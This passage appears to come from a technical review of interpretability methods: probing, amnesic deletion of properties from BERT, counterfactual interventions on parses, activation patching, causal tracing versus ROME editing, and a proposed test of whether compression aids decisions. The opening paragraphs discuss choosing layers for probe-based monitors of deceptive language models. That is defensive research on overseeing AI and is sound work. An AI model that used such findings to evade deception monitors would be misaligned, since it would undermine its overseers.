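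If developers apply a label-free index to one set of conversations with one readout, it gives each layer a single score, so it selects the same layer for every monitor, whether the monitor is for deception or high stakes. Developers also need labels to train the monitor, and they can use the same labels to choose the layer.

Geometry could be more useful when the labelled examples differ from the text being monitored. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on simple factual statements, with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, but tested them on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Developers often have plenty of unlabelled text from real use and could measure its geometry, but none of these studies tested whether that helps. A direct test would train one monitor on the layer chosen by cross-validation and another on the layer chosen from the geometry of the unlabelled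 text, then compare how well they detect deception in real conversations.

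## Whether the model uses what probes and geometry find

A probe can flag deception reliably even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. Claims about how BERT parses a sentence, or how a decoder reaches an answer, therefore need evidence that the output would change if the property or the shape of the representation were different. To test this, researchers intervene on the hidden states by removing a property, changing its value, or copying a state from one run into another, and then measure the effect on the output.

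### Properties that training did not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network encodes a property that is useless for its task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

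Probes then predicted tense from the sentence vectors. For an encoder that averaged the states of a recurrent network, the probes scored 82.8% when training had held tense constant and 82.9% when it had not, with chance at 50%. Results were similar for predicting whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, and it was again almost the same with and without variation in tense.

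They also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. This had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less well when the network's vectors were smaller. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks keep information irrelevant to the task.

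None of these networks was a transformer, but a transformer's residual stream can carry unneeded information at least as easily. The experiments also don't show whether an ordinary network uses tense when tense is informative. Testing that requires changing the hidden states.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT-base and measured how well it could still predict words. They first trained a linear classifier for the property, then deleted the directions it relied on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

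$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w,$$

which turns $(3,1)$ into $(0,1)$ if $w=(1,0)$. They trained a new classifier on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until a classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. For a set of 12 parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

Deleting that many directions could hurt performance regardless of what they encode, so the team also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table gives results in percent for the last layer, with the full sentence visible to BERT. Without deletion, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

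| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, random deletion | Word prediction, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
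| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but unused, at least in BERT's last layer. A probe finds them there far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed. In a test that hid the word to be predicted and deleted information about phrase ends from each layer in turn, the deletion did the most harm at layer 6, so BERT may use this information earlier.

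Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm done by deleting a property (an absolute value of about 0.09). This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. The measure of harm includes the damage from deleting very different numbers of directions. For dependency labels, deleting 738 random directions was nearly as bad as deleting the property. If harm is instead measured as the gap between the last two columns of the table, its correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.58. Both correlations rest on six properties, which are too few to establish either figure.

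Another control gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its output step. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so deleting the dependency information had also destroyed other information.

Deleting part-of-speech information affected some kinds of words much more than others. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In the sentences the team inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". It seems to need part-of-speech information mainly to know that a function word belongs in a position.

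The layers that mattered most also differed from those that probing had suggested. Tenney and colleagues' probes placed part-of-speech information lowest in the network. When the word was visible, however, deleting this information reduced performance most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. A probe could read it from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues interpret this as showing which layers process part of speech, rather than which layers it is easy to extract from.

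Their own results suggest that layer 11 may look important partly because almost no layers come after it to restore deleted information, the same problem that invalidated Henry's comparison of concept directions. After a deletion in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, so BERT had largely rebuilt the information. After deletions in higher layers, the gap was 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, layer 3 and the layers around it mattered most, along with layer 12.

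### Moving a state from one parse to another

Deleting a property shows whether it matters. A more specific test is to change its value and check whether the output changes to match. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, ran this test on sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

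They trained structural probes on each layer of BERT-large and chose the tree for one of the two readings. Then they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the hidden states in small steps until the probe's output matched that tree:

$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'}\,L\big(p(z'),\,s\big).$$

Here $z'$ starts as the original hidden states, $p$ is the probe, $s$ is the chosen tree, $L$ measures the mismatch and $\eta$ sets the step size. The remaining layers processed the altered states. If BERT uses the same encoding of the tree as the probe, the first tree should make "were" more likely and the second should make "was" more likely.

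In 243 such sentences, using a non-linear version of the distance probe, the plural tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than the singular tree did from layer 4 to layer 21. The method also worked on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one parse calls for a noun or pronoun and the other for an adverb.

Depth probes, however, had no consistent effect, and neither kind of probe worked on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. The probes recovered syntax from that model accurately, but its answers depended more on the layer where the team intervened than on the tree they chose. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model might not use this syntactic information, but said they could not prove it.

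In a follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, an overlapping team (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) showed why such a negative result can mislead. They consider a hidden state that stores the same syntactic information twice, in $x$ and in $y$. If the probe reads only $x$ and the rest of the model reads only $y$, changing $x$ does not affect the output, even though the model depends on syntax.

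They found signs of such redundancy in BERT-base. At layer 4, they estimated that the first half of each word's vector held 2.2 nats of information about the word's depth in the tree, and the second half 2.6. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) If the halves didn't overlap, the whole vector would hold at least 4.8 nats, but they estimated only 2.7. These estimates are lower bounds, so if the one for the whole vector is too low, the overlap is smaller than it appears, but the gap is wide.

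Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the probe's input at each training step so that the probe would learn to use every copy of the information. Depth probes trained with 40% of the input hidden clearly shifted BERT's predictions, whereas ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. The new probes also revealed an effect of syntax in some fine-tuned models, and Tucker and colleagues used them to improve a question-answering model by adding syntactic information to its hidden states. The earlier null result was therefore at least partly due to the probe.

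Elazar and colleagues kept deleting until no linear classifier could find another copy, so their deletions are less exposed to this problem, although a non-linear copy could still survive.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are equal for every real text, and that the output depends on

$$z + 10\,(x-y).$$

The second term is always zero in normal use, so the property stored in $x$ and $y$ has no effect. If a researcher moves the state by 1 along $x$, the output changes by 10, because the intervention has created a state that no text produces. Tucker, Qian and Levy's positive results are hard to explain this way, because in two different constructions the predictions moved in the direction each parse implies. A drop in accuracy alone after an intervention would be much weaker evidence.

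### Copying a state into another run

Activation patching reduces this risk by using states the model itself produced. Wiegreffe and colleagues used it to find where a model chooses an answer letter. A researcher saves a hidden state from a run on one prompt and substitutes it for the matching state in a run on another prompt. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied state carried information that the later layers can use. The combination of states may still be unnatural, because the other tokens' states come from a different run.

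A variant called causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs at one token, over a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

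$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their effect would be 0.5.

ROME edits a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. Its developers used average tracing results to decide which block to edit. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits at that layer should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, states correctly.

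Facts with a stronger tracing effect were not easier to edit. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit, they were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the tracing effect had hardly any relation to editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. It scored above 96% on average at eight of the nine layers tested and did worse only at the last, which left little variation among the other eight for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

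They propose that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Tracing finds where a run carries information about the fact, while editing tests where changing the weights can alter the output. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. The layer where a probe reads a property best may be different from both, so a claim that a model stores something "at layer 6" is incomplete unless it names the test that found it there.

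### What a probe predicts and what patching achieves

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes that could predict whether a chain-of-thought state would produce the right answer when patched into an immediate-answer run (a "recovering" state) or not (a "failed" state). This doesn't show that the probes had found what makes a state produce the right answer.

To study this, they averaged a question's recovering states into $c^+$ and its failed states into $c^-$, and defined the direction

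$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

They ran the model on the same question again, rotating the last token's state at one late layer to point along $d$ without changing its length. The table shows average accuracy over 25 tasks, in percent.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
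| Rotated to the mean of its failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

The labels that define each direction depend on knowing the right answer, so the 85% and 86% do not measure what the models could achieve unaided. An average of states that each lead to the right answer may largely contain that answer, particularly in tasks with only two options. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed about where it was when the models answered immediately. But on school mathematics problems, the rotated Llama wrote short calculations, averaging 39 tokens instead of 179, so there the direction seems to start a computation as well.

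Probing and intervention gave different results in two cases. On Causal Judgement, Qwen's probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, yet rotation raised accuracy to 86%, compared with 55% for written reasoning. The states held usable information that the linear probe did not detect. In the other case, the probes worked on new questions, but the task's average direction did not help even on the questions it came from. The features that recovering states share, and that a probe can detect, are evidently not enough to produce an answer. They may indicate that an answer is available without specifying which one.

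The probe's weights would also have been a poor direction for moving the states. Their median cosine similarity with the pattern that separates the two groups of states was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. For example, suppose one coordinate contains a property plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are $(1,-1)$, but states that differ in the property differ along $(1,0)$. Moving a state along the weights would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property.

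Even a well-chosen direction can lower accuracy if the intervention is too strong. Rotating the state once to point along the mean of the recovering states gave 80% accuracy in Llama and 82% in Qwen, but rotating it at every generated token reduced both to 6%. The length of the state mattered less. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% when the team inserted $d$ at half to four times its normal length, but fell to 70% and 60% at a quarter. Researchers therefore need to vary the strength of an intervention before they interpret its failure.

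### How to test whether compression helps a decision

Intrinsic dimension is harder to test in this way because it describes the states for many questions together, while the model processes one question at a time. A layer therefore cannot respond to the dimension itself. The claim that compression helps a decision must mean that some layers remove details of each question that are irrelevant to the answer, and that later layers choose more reliably as a result.

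Joshi and colleagues' evidence for the link is correlational, and Cheng and colleagues only proposed an experiment that constrains a layer's dimension. The interventions in *The Shape of Wisdom* show that a state's position matters, but they don't show that the spread around an answer's central point matters. Tight clusters aren't necessary for a correct choice, since the small models Doimo and colleagues studied chose correctly without them under few-shot prompting.

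When Elazar and colleagues removed 264 of BERT's 768 directions at random, its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. This doesn't test the dimension of the representations themselves, because the deletions only limit the space around them. A curved surface of 30 dimensions, for example, will normally still have 30 after projection into the remaining 504.

A suitable experiment would use multiple-choice questions that a model answers well above chance, and a layer just after the peak in intrinsic dimension. Researchers would first find the directions that carry the answer, using a probe, and confirm them by patching. Among the directions at right angles to these, they would identify the ones in which variation shrinks most after the peak. If $Q$ is the projection onto those shrinking directions and $\mu$ is the mean state, the intervention replaces each state $h$ with

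$$h' = h + (\alpha-1)\,Q(h-\mu).$$

With $\alpha=1$ nothing changes. A larger $\alpha$ restores variation that the model had reduced, and a smaller one compresses the states further. The part of the state that carries the answer stays the same throughout. Several checks would be necessary:

- The researchers should estimate the dimension again after the change, because stretching every direction equally would leave it as it was.
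- Variation should stay within the range found at the peak, so that the states remain close to ones the model normally produces.
- Changes of the same size in directions that had not shrunk would show how much harm comes from any disturbance.
- Exchanging the $Q$ components of two questions with the same answer would preserve the spread but mix up the content. If this alone lowers accuracy, those directions hold something the model needs, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of compression.

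If compression helps, accuracy or confidence should fall more than in the control directions as $\alpha$ rises above 1. Compressing the states early, at the peak, should also make the answer appear in an earlier layer or become more reliable. If compression only accompanies the decision, the estimated dimension will change while the answers stay the same.

Later layers could hide an effect by compressing the states again, just as BERT rebuilt part-of-speech information after it was deleted. So the researchers would have to repeat the change at each following layer and confirm that the dimension remains high all the way to the output. If the answers still did not change, the fall in dimension would be a by-product of how decoders process a prompt.
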